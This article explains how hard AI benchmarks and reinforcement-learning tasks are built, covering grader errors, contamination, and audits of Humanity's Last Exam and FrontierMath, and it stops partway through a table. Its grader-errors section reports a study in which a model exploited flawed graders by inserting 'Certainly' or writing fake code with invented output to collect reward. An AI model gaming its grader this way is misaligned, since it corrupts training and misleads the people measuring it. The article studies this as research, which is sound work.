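# How hard AI benchmarks are built, and how the same methods produce training data

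## What a test item and a training task have in common

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI models. The tasks may be school mathematics problems with an answer key, or faulty programs to repair. Companies that develop large language models publish benchmark scores with each release and use many more privately to choose between versions of a model during training. They also train models on the same kinds of tasks, a practice that Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, trace to OpenAI's o1 model. In this training, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A task that current models fail and that a machine can score reliably is useful for both testing and training, so the same people often build both benchmarks and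 training tasks.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was used for years to test new methods. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), accuracy on it is now about 99.87% and researchers consider it essentially solved. Newer benchmarks saturate faster. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 30–40% to above 80% in about a year, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

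In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models on each of 60 text benchmarks with the noise expected from a finite number of test items. On 29 of the 60, the gap was smaller than about 0.6 of its standard error, which they class as high or very high saturation. The share was already 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to show whether it helps.

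The ceiling is often below 100%. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert says it is usually 90–95% because some answer keys are wrong.

### "Hard" and "verifiable"

A task is hard if a given set of models, at a given date, seldom solves it with given tools and a given number of tries. A low pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is weak evidence of difficulty, since an impossible task has a low pass rate too. Anthropic's engineers warn that when a frontier model fails a task in all 100 tries, the task is most often broken. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a typical fault in a task whose prompt didn't specify where to save a script, although the tests checked only one location. The builder therefore needs separate evidence that a task is solvable, such as a worked solution that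 passes the grader, or a second expert who solves the task blind.

As for verifiability, Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the gap between the effort of solving and the effort of checking. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A builder can widen the gap by working in advance, for instance by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases for a program. Wei lists five properties of a task that suits training:

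- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree.

Jason Wei argues that it is easier to train AI on a task when solutions can be checked objectively, quickly, in large numbers and with little noise, and when they can be ranked by quality. Most popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions but not the last, since they only pass or fail an answer. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, which is uncertain. His narrower point, that anyone who can verify solutions automatically can also build a training task, is true almost by definition.

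Tasks that are hard for current models are often difficult to check automatically. Much expert work has no short answer to compare a response against, and current models can already do much of what a program can check in a second.

### One bug, used three ways

Suppose a software library for handling dates has a bug, and adding one year to 29 February 2024 crashes the program. The maintainers have since fixed the bug, and the result is now 28 February 2025. A task builder takes the code from before the fix and assembles the following parts.

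The prompt describes the crash, states the result the library should give, and asks for a fix. The environment is a copy of the code with an operating system and tools for reading, editing and running files. The grader is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that call the repaired function and compare its output with the correct output. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass after the fix, while the rest already passed and must still pass. The model never sees the tests. The reference solution is the maintainers' own change. The builder first runs it through the grader, and if it fails, something is wrong with the task. A rollout is one complete attempt by a model, from its first look at the files to its last edit. The word "task" here means the prompt and the grader together.

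When the task is used as a test item, it measures the model without changing it. A developer runs the model on the task, perhaps several times, and averages the result with those from hundreds of other tasks.

In reinforcement learning, the developer collects several rollouts of the same task and turns each verdict into a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training procedure then changes the model's parameters to make rollouts like the rewarded ones more likely.

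For supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps only the rollouts that passed and trains a model to reproduce them step by step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning. It needs only one passing rollout per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different outcomes. In DeepSeek's experiments, the method worked markedly better when rollouts were sampled from the model as it changed during training than when they all came from the starting model.

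### Learning from a group of attempts

The same report introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a standard algorithm for this kind of training. For each task the model produces a group of G rollouts. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the rollout's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the steps of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight attempts at the date bug pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on grader errors, notes that some later variants leave out the division by s. These variants still compare each reward with the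 mean.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it always solves or never solves. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Groups Split* that dropping the division does not help.

How often a group is mixed follows from the pass rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so that

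chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a task once in fifty tries, p = 0.02. With eight attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.98^8, or about 85%, and the chance that all succeed is negligible, so the chance of a mixed group is about 15%. With 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used per question, the chance that all fail drops to about 27% and the chance of a mixed group rises to about 73%.

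| Pass rate | Mixed group, G = 8 | Mixed group, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 57% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.98 | 15% | 73% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A group of 64 rollouts gives a good chance of learning from one particular hard task, but it does not reduce the compute that hard tasks require. The same 64 rollouts, split into groups of eight across eight equally hard tasks, would give 1.2 mixed groups on average. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) show that small groups can miss many problems a model can solve. A small mathematics model solved 26.5% of a problem set with one try per problem and 81.3% with 256 tries, though some of the late successes may be lucky guesses at a final answer.

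Training on tasks like the date bug wastes many rollouts. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on repository repairs, using batches of 64 tasks with eight rollouts each. On average, only about 26 of the 64 groups contained both passes and failures. They also show that the signal is strongest near a pass rate of 50%. With eight attempts, one success gives seven pairs of a passing and a failing attempt to contrast, while four successes give sixteen. A common remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and keep sampling until the batch is full. Buyers of training tasks often ask for a minimum pass rate for the same reason.

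Training tasks also saturate. When a model's pass rate on a task rises from 0.55 to 0.92, as in an example from Ellison and colleagues, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both passes and failures falls from 99% to about 49%.

### What a test needs instead

A test needs headroom, meaning items that current models fail. If no model has ever fixed the date bug, it is useless for reinforcement learning today. But if someone has shown that the bug can be fixed, it may still be an excellent test item, because the next model may be the first to fix it.

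A benchmark must also separate models, whereas reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts by one model. An item that every model passes or every model fails does not help separate them. A benchmark also needs enough items to distinguish a real difference from noise. The standard error of a score s on n items is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). For two models scoring near 80% on a 100-item test, that is 4 percentage points each, and their scores must differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 items, a difference of 3.5 points is enough. This is why Akhtar and colleagues found that short benchmarks saturate more readily.

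Test items must also be absent from the model's training data. If that data included the maintainers' repair of the date bug, the model may pass by recalling it. Researchers call this overlap contamination, and the term covers close variants as well as exact copies. Developers guard against it by searching training data for benchmark material and removing it (decontamination), by holding some tasks back as a held-out set, or by excluding files that contain a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark authors insert for that purpose. All of these measures can fail, and detecting memorisation afterwards requires separate methods. Reinforcement learning has no corresponding requirement, but once a developer has trained a model on the date bug, that model's score on it is no longer a fair measurement.

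### What grader errors do

A grader can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). If the hidden tests for the date bug require a particular error message not specified in the prompt, they will reject a correct repair that lacks it. Tests that check only 29 February 2024 would accept a patch that handles that date but leaves the bug in place for every other leap year.

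In a test, false negatives limit how high a model can score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…". After Anthropic's researchers corrected such faults and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. False positives inflate a score by counting successes that don't reflect skill. Either error can also change how models rank. The evaluation organisation METR found that some of its own tasks had instructions to reach a stated threshold, but the grader required models to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions therefore scored worse than models that ignored them.

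In training, a false negative withholds reward from a correct answer. If two of eight repairs are right and the grader rejects one of them, the rejected repair gets an advantage of about −0.38, the same as the wrong ones, and the update pushes the model away from a correct fix. If only one repair is right and the grader rejects it, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. *TinyV* (2025) found that a rule-based checker of mathematical answers produced more all-wrong groups than a language model grading the same rollouts, especially early in training. False negatives are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct.

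A false positive rewards the shortcut, so the model uses it more in the next round. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deliberately adding flaws to a grader for decimal sums. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound grader, but stalled at 64.3% with the first flaw and fell to 0.6% with the second. Adding "Certainly" was easy and didn't harm the arithmetic, but it earned full reward whether or not the sum was right. With the "python" flaw, the model began writing fake program code with invented output. A grader that wrongly rejected one answer format mostly just delayed learning, because the model stopped using that format.

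Random errors do less damage. They multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, so a grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones leaves 70% of the signal. Models differ in how much noise they tolerate. In the results that Gupta and Joshi collect, one model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions inverted, compared with 76% without noise, while another collapsed when 30% were inverted.

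Evidence from graders with natural flaws is less consistent. In the code-training experiments of *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), tests that failed correct code made the model plateau early at a mediocre level, and adding problems with weak tests made accuracy drop suddenly midway through training. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison on short Python problems in which leaky tests had only a bounded average effect on held-out accuracy, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code stayed flat during training. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a loophole does serious harm when the model can find it and reuse it across tasks, while a gap specific to one task gives the model less to exploit.

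### Training halves and test halves

For most of the history of machine learning, training and test examples came from the same dataset. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes how researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, used the first however they liked, and ranked models on the second. Because the same process had produced both sets, the test measured performance on new examples of a familiar kind. GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems, were still split this way. *DeepSeekMath* describes reinforcement learning on about 144,000 questions related to these two datasets, then reports scores of 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, labelling both as in-domain.

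As such datasets became too easy for models, benchmark builders turned to graduate students and professors for harder questions. These questions were scarce and expensive, and many of the resulting benchmarks had no training set. Training on anything similar to their questions was considered a fault.

Reinforcement learning made test-like tasks useful for training too, because it requires only a prompt and a reliable grader, not a worked solution to imitate. Benchmark builders already produce both. According to Lambert, training and evaluation increasingly share the same environment code, and a public hub run by the company Prime Intellect offers more than 2,500 environments that also serve as tests. Training is now by far the larger market. An employee of one start-up that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarking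 by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

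## Humanity's Last Exam: keeping the questions that models fail

The most direct way to give a test headroom is to collect many questions, try them on the best current models, and keep those the models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known benchmark built this way. It contains 2,500 questions from more than a hundred academic subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, released it in early 2025. They wanted a successor to tests such as MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions on which leading models had scored above 90%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes in full how HLE was built.

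### GPQA: difficulty measured on people

In 2023, Rein and colleagues had instead used people to test the difficulty of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote the questions. Two other specialists in the same field then answered each question, as did three people with similar training in another field. These outsiders could search the web for as long as they liked but could not consult an AI model. The specialists got about 65% right. The outsiders got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Rein and colleagues took the gap between the two groups as evidence that the questions require expertise that web search can't replace.

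The design also checks the answer key, because specialists and outsiders will both tend to miss a question whose key is wrong, and the gap between them disappears. A stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, contains the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders did not. The drawback is that every question takes up the time of five skilled people besides its writer. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index of model capability because models had saturated the test.

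### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Humanity's Last Exam measured the difficulty of questions by testing them on models, which is practical to do tens of thousands of times. It offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

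Each contributor filled in a form with the question, the answer, a detailed solution, the subject, and their name and institution. A machine had to be able to check the answer against a key. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. For example, the answer to one question is the number of paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion, and anything a simple web search could answer.

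A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades each response by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the answer key. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal, and small numerical differences. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. This makes grading quick and fairly consistent, but the grader can't detect errors in the answer key.

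Before submission, each question went to a panel of models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images, joined them for text-only ones. An exact-match question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could survive one correct answer, since a model might have guessed. (The main text of the *Nature* paper words the multiple-choice rule differently: the models had to do worse on average than random guessing.)

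The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each of these questions one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it more precise. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the best of the improved questions. About 6,000 candidates reached this stage, and the organisers drew from them a public set and a private set, which they keep back to detect overfitting.

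Reviewers checked that questions followed the guidelines, but they did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Many submissions were so specialised that a full check would have taken hours. After the first public release, which had 3,000 questions according to Scale AI, the organisers paid the public to report errors and checked each report themselves, with the question's author where necessary. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. Scale AI replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool, leaving 2,500 in the present set.

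### Why a difficulty filter concentrates errors

A model fails a question when its answer differs from the key, so if the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly fails. A filter that keeps only the questions models fail therefore keeps nearly every question with a wrong key, while it removes most of the questions with correct keys.

Invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and that the models fail all 50. Suppose they also fail 10% of the 950 sound questions, which is 95. The filter then passes 145 questions, and 50 of them, or 34%, are wrong. The error rate has risen from 5% to 34% although nobody has made a new mistake. In general, if a share e of submissions have wrong keys, and models fail a share f of the sound ones, then

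share of wrong keys among survivors = e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

The better the models, the smaller f becomes and the worse the surviving set:

| Sound questions that models fail | Survivors out of 1,000 | Survivors with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 20% | 240 | 21% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 2% | 69 | 72% |

These figures assume that models never match a wrong key. They sometimes do, by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's author, so the true effect is somewhat weaker. Review weakens it further. If reviewers in the example catch half the wrong keys and reject no sound questions, the final share of wrong keys falls from 34% to 21%. Reviewers who don't solve the questions will catch fewer.

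HLE's rules may also have raised the error rate before the filter was applied. Contributors could revise a question that the models had solved and try again. The organisers encouraged revisions, such as changing the number of answer options, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A revision can make a question deeper, but it can also make it vaguer, which is just as effective at making models fail and earns the same prize.

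### What the audits found

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a mix of human review and AI analysis. For 29% of the questions, plus or minus 3.7 points, FutureHouse found peer-reviewed work that directly contradicted the official answer or its reasoning. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. Researchers have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and theory predicts that it would be a solid. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to defeat models, which it believed had produced trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers. It also released a smaller set of questions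 that had passed its checks.

The organisers responded by reviewing a subset of questions covering biology, chemistry and health. They used several reviewers per question, let each question's author answer objections, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to reject a question. That is near the bottom of FutureHouse's range, so the two audits roughly agree on how often an expert objects. They differ mainly on how many objections remained after discussion with the author. The organisers cite cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter.

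They also say that some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options. These points are less reassuring. Both kinds of question may be fair, but outsiders have no good way to check the answer key, and a benchmark with automatic grading depends entirely on it.

The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They had students from leading American universities solve 200 questions in full, removed or revised questions with faults like those the students found, and repeated the exercise on another 200. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a separate study of reasoning in physics, reported a similar rate. Its reviewers closely examined 99 exact-match physics questions that need several steps of reasoning, and judged the official answers to 16 of them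 incorrect or physically impossible.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Qwen model team at the Chinese company Alibaba and covers all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside specialists judged the problem, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Internal experts weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and another expert chose between the proposals or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain" because the experts could neither confirm nor repair them.

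The 73% figure overstates how much of HLE is wrong, because many revisions corrected only notation or the worked solution, which is not used in scoring. The team also limited its repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct, and put doubtful questions from other fields in the uncertain group. Still, errors in the answer key were common. Among questions that did not pass the first stage, 37% of those in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine had an invalid answer.

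Zhai and colleagues ran models on the original and revised text-only questions to see how much these faults had affected scores. The last two columns below cover only questions whose problem statement or answer the researchers had changed.

| Model | Whole set, original | Whole set, revised | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
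| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

The models ranked in the same order on the whole set before and after the revision, but some gaps between their scores changed. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by seven points before the revision and five after.

The repaired questions were also easier for models than the revised set as a whole. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 47% of them, compared with 36% of the whole set, and Grok 4.1 solved 43%, compared with 29%. This fits the filter calculation, which predicts that many of these questions got into the benchmark because their answer keys were wrong, not because they were hard. The evidence is only suggestive, because models helped to find the faults and draft the repairs, so some new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give.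 Bad questions may also remain in the uncertain group, which would lower the score on the whole set.

### Scores since the release

The organisers report that three older models scored very low on the final set of 2,500 questions, with GPT-4o at 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1% and o1 at 8.0%. All three had been used to select the questions, so low scores were guaranteed. The scores were above zero because a model that failed a question once may solve it on another attempt. The organisers warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

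Later models' scores are more informative because those models were not used to select the questions. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the organisers' tests, and by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached the 40% shown above. Wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and a model can score higher only by reproducing the errors. The organisers have announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach this ceiling.

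In October 2026, the evaluator Artificial Analysis switched from the original set to HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 500 of the questions test reasoning and 500 test knowledge, and another language model compares each answer to the key. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on HLE-Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

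### Humanity's First Exam: failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark Google published in November 2026, selects questions that models fail but people don't find hard. Its 544 prompts test skills such as counting objects in a picture, telling which way an arrow points, or reordering a list. In one prompt, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

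The builders started with failures that users had posted on social media, sorted them into 23 elementary skills, and wrote new prompts for each skill. They ran every prompt four times on each of five models and kept it if any model failed once or more. This condition is much looser than HLE's, which required every model to fail an exact-match question. They then wrote four variants of each prompt by renaming things or rearranging a picture, and required each variant to cause at least one failure too. This gave 315 families of five prompts each.

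A wrong answer key would pass this filter as easily as it passed HLE's, so the builders also tested the prompts on people. Four people who had not seen a family's original prompt tried to solve it without tools, usually taking a minute or two, and the family stayed only if at least three of them got it right. That removed 64 families. An audit of the remaining 251 then removed another 115 for ambiguity, wrong answers, trouble with the grader, or variants that changed the task. The audit shows how many defects can remain after people have solved the original prompts, but 115 out of 251 is not an error rate for single prompts, because a fault in the original prompt, or in two of its variants, removed the whole family. The builders cut each of the 136 surviving families to four prompts and kept about 80% of them private.

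The best models now answer nearly all of these prompts correctly on a single try, so Kelly and colleagues designed their main score to measure consistency. They sampled six responses to each prompt and calculated the chance that four drawn from the six would all be correct. If five of the six are correct, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance of drawing four correct responses is only one in three. A family's score is the product of the chances for its four prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the family measure. Claude Fable 5.2 drops from 93.4% to 73.7%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 95.6% to 80.5%. Visual perception errors account for about 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested.

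People solved only the original prompts, so the human check does not cover the variants. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors. The auditors had found nothing wrong with that variant. It may expose a weakness that these models share, or the auditors may have missed a fault. Having a few people attempt it would help show which.

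### The same measurement in training data

Developers also check models' answers against an answer key to choose questions for reinforcement learning, but they keep different questions. As the previous section explained, a model learns nothing from a question on which all its attempts fail. The filter calculation shows that many of these questions will also have wrong keys. In the example with 1,000 submissions, excluding every question the models failed would remove all 50 with wrong keys, along with 95 sound and difficult ones. That loss is often acceptable for a training set with hundreds of thousands of candidates.

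Several teams make this trade-off. Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), an openly released training project, removed questions that a model never solved or solved too easily. The Chinese company Skywork did much the same for its Skywork-OR1 models (2025). It sampled 16 answers to each mathematics question and removed questions whose answers were all wrong or all correct. Skywork measured this separately for models of different sizes, because a question that a small model never solves may be useful for a larger one.

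The French company Mistral retested never-solved questions with a stronger model when it trained its Magistral models (2025). An existing model first attempted each question 16 times, and the team set aside the questions it never solved and those it solved too often. They trained a stronger model on the remaining questions and used it to grade the entire original collection again. The stronger model sometimes solved questions that the first model never had, so those could go into the training set. The team also removed questions on which most of the stronger model's answers agreed with each other but not with the answer key, because they assumed the key was probably wrong. The two rounds cut about 500,000 questions to 38,000.

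Agreement among attempts is useful evidence that the answer key is wrong, but a model may also make the same mistake 16 times on a sound question. The rule then deletes a question that would have exposed the mistake. Zhai and colleagues used a similar signal in their audit of HLE, but an expert then looked at each flagged question again. Expert review would cost far too much for half a million training questions.

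Another option is to let developers set their own difficulty limits. Big-Math (2025), a public collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, reports how often a small Llama model solved each problem in 64 attempts. Problems that the Llama model never solved stay in the collection for anyone training a stronger model.

Training sets also need protection against lucky guesses, which earn a reward for bad reasoning. For its Kimi k1.5 model (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It then had a model guess the answers to the remaining questions without working them out, and removed any that the model guessed correctly within eight tries. HLE's organisers accepted more of this risk by keeping multiple-choice questions, and models scored higher on these than on exact-answer ones.

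## FrontierMath: a maths benchmark commissioned by a developer

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Epoch worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, olympiad question writers and Fields Medal winners, whereas Humanity's Last Exam took questions from anyone who could write one that current models couldn't answer. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark in November 2024 and reported that none of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

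### Problems with a computable answer

The answer to a FrontierMath problem is an exact integer, a matrix, or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A program can compare a model's answer with the problem writer's in moments. Mathematicians normally answer a research question with a proof, which another expert has to read, and that is too slow for a benchmark that developers run on every new model.

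Problem writers had to use large numbers or complicated objects as answers, so that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing them without doing the mathematics. The problems also had to be new and unpublished. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and looked for shortcuts to the answer.

The 300 problems fall into three tiers, from hard undergraduate and olympiad questions to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that each author spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem with a checkable answer.

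In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a model submits its answer as a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and returns an object of a stated type. The grader runs the function for at most 30 seconds and compares the result with the problem author's answer. A match earns one point and anything else earns none. A function can build a large matrix exactly, which is safer than having the model type it out. The time limit prevents the model from submitting a long search in place of an answer. Before submitting, the model can reason and run code for up to a million tokens (word fragments). It also has to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

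A model can therefore earn the point with a number it has not justified. When Tier 4 appeared, models had solved three of its problems at least once, and 量子位 reports that those solutions relied on correct but insufficiently justified assumptions. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a former olympiad medallist suggested more broadly that many problems with numerical answers need little creativity once the solver knows the field. OpenAI had reported a score of 32% for its o3-mini model, but the medallist could not get the model to solve harder high-school competition problems that required proofs. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, replied that OpenAI had obtained the high score with far more reasoning time than the public model had, so the format of the problems explains only part of the discrepancy.

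### Who owned the problems

OpenAI owns the 300 commissioned problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems for which it receives only the statements. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

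Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. Epoch told some of them that an AI company was funding the work, but not which one. Its contract allowed that disclosure but required OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's name. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

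Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, later took responsibility publicly. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder and refused any deal that kept contributors uninformed. He also disclosed that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was verbal. OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as a strongly held-out test set, and Besiroglu said that the company fully supported the separate set of 50 problems. He argued that developers benefit from a test their models have not been trained on. Besiroglu has since left Epoch to co-lead Mechanize, a start-up that builds benchmarks and training data.

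Critics remained concerned. One contributor pointed out that outsiders had no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and that developers often train on test material without noticing. Others objected that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them.

A developer can run several versions of a model on the problems and keep the one with the best score, or drop a training method that lowers the score. Even though the problems never enter the training data, the reported score is then biased upwards, because the chosen version's score is partly due to luck. Suppose that ten versions would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run. On 300 problems, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the best of the ten would average about 29% if their errors were independent. In practice the effect is smaller, since versions of the same model fail many of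 the same problems. The developer may also come to favour methods that suit this style of problem.

The verbal agreement covered only training on the problems. Some critics were less concerned about contamination than about the problems being used in another way to speed up AI progress, because they thought mathematicians had contributed to measure that progress. The 300 problems would be of little use for training anyway, since an ordinary reinforcement-learning set has tens of thousands of questions.

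Later results make large-scale memorisation of Tier 4 unlikely. OpenAI has 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions, and Epoch holds out another 20. A model that had memorised solutions should do better on OpenAI's 28, but Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of them and 10 of the held-out 20. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of OpenAI's problems and 55% of the held-out ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't address the other concern, that a training method might be chosen for its FrontierMath score, since such a method would probably help on both sets.

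When Epoch tested o3-mini independently, it measured 11%, about a third of OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better tools or more computing time, and it tested on an earlier selection of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

### The 2026 audit

When Epoch first released the benchmark, it had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time. About 1 in 20 needed correction, a rate that Besiroglu and colleagues considered comparable to those of other major datasets.

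Faults kept turning up, however. The LessWrong post reported a nonsensical formula in the first public sample problem, which took five minutes to spot but had been online for four months. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected a grader error in one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another. It also found that several models had answered a public sample problem with 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as worded but not what its author had intended.

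OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位, and Epoch began an independent audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the AI-assisted stage had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, changed even more:

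| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
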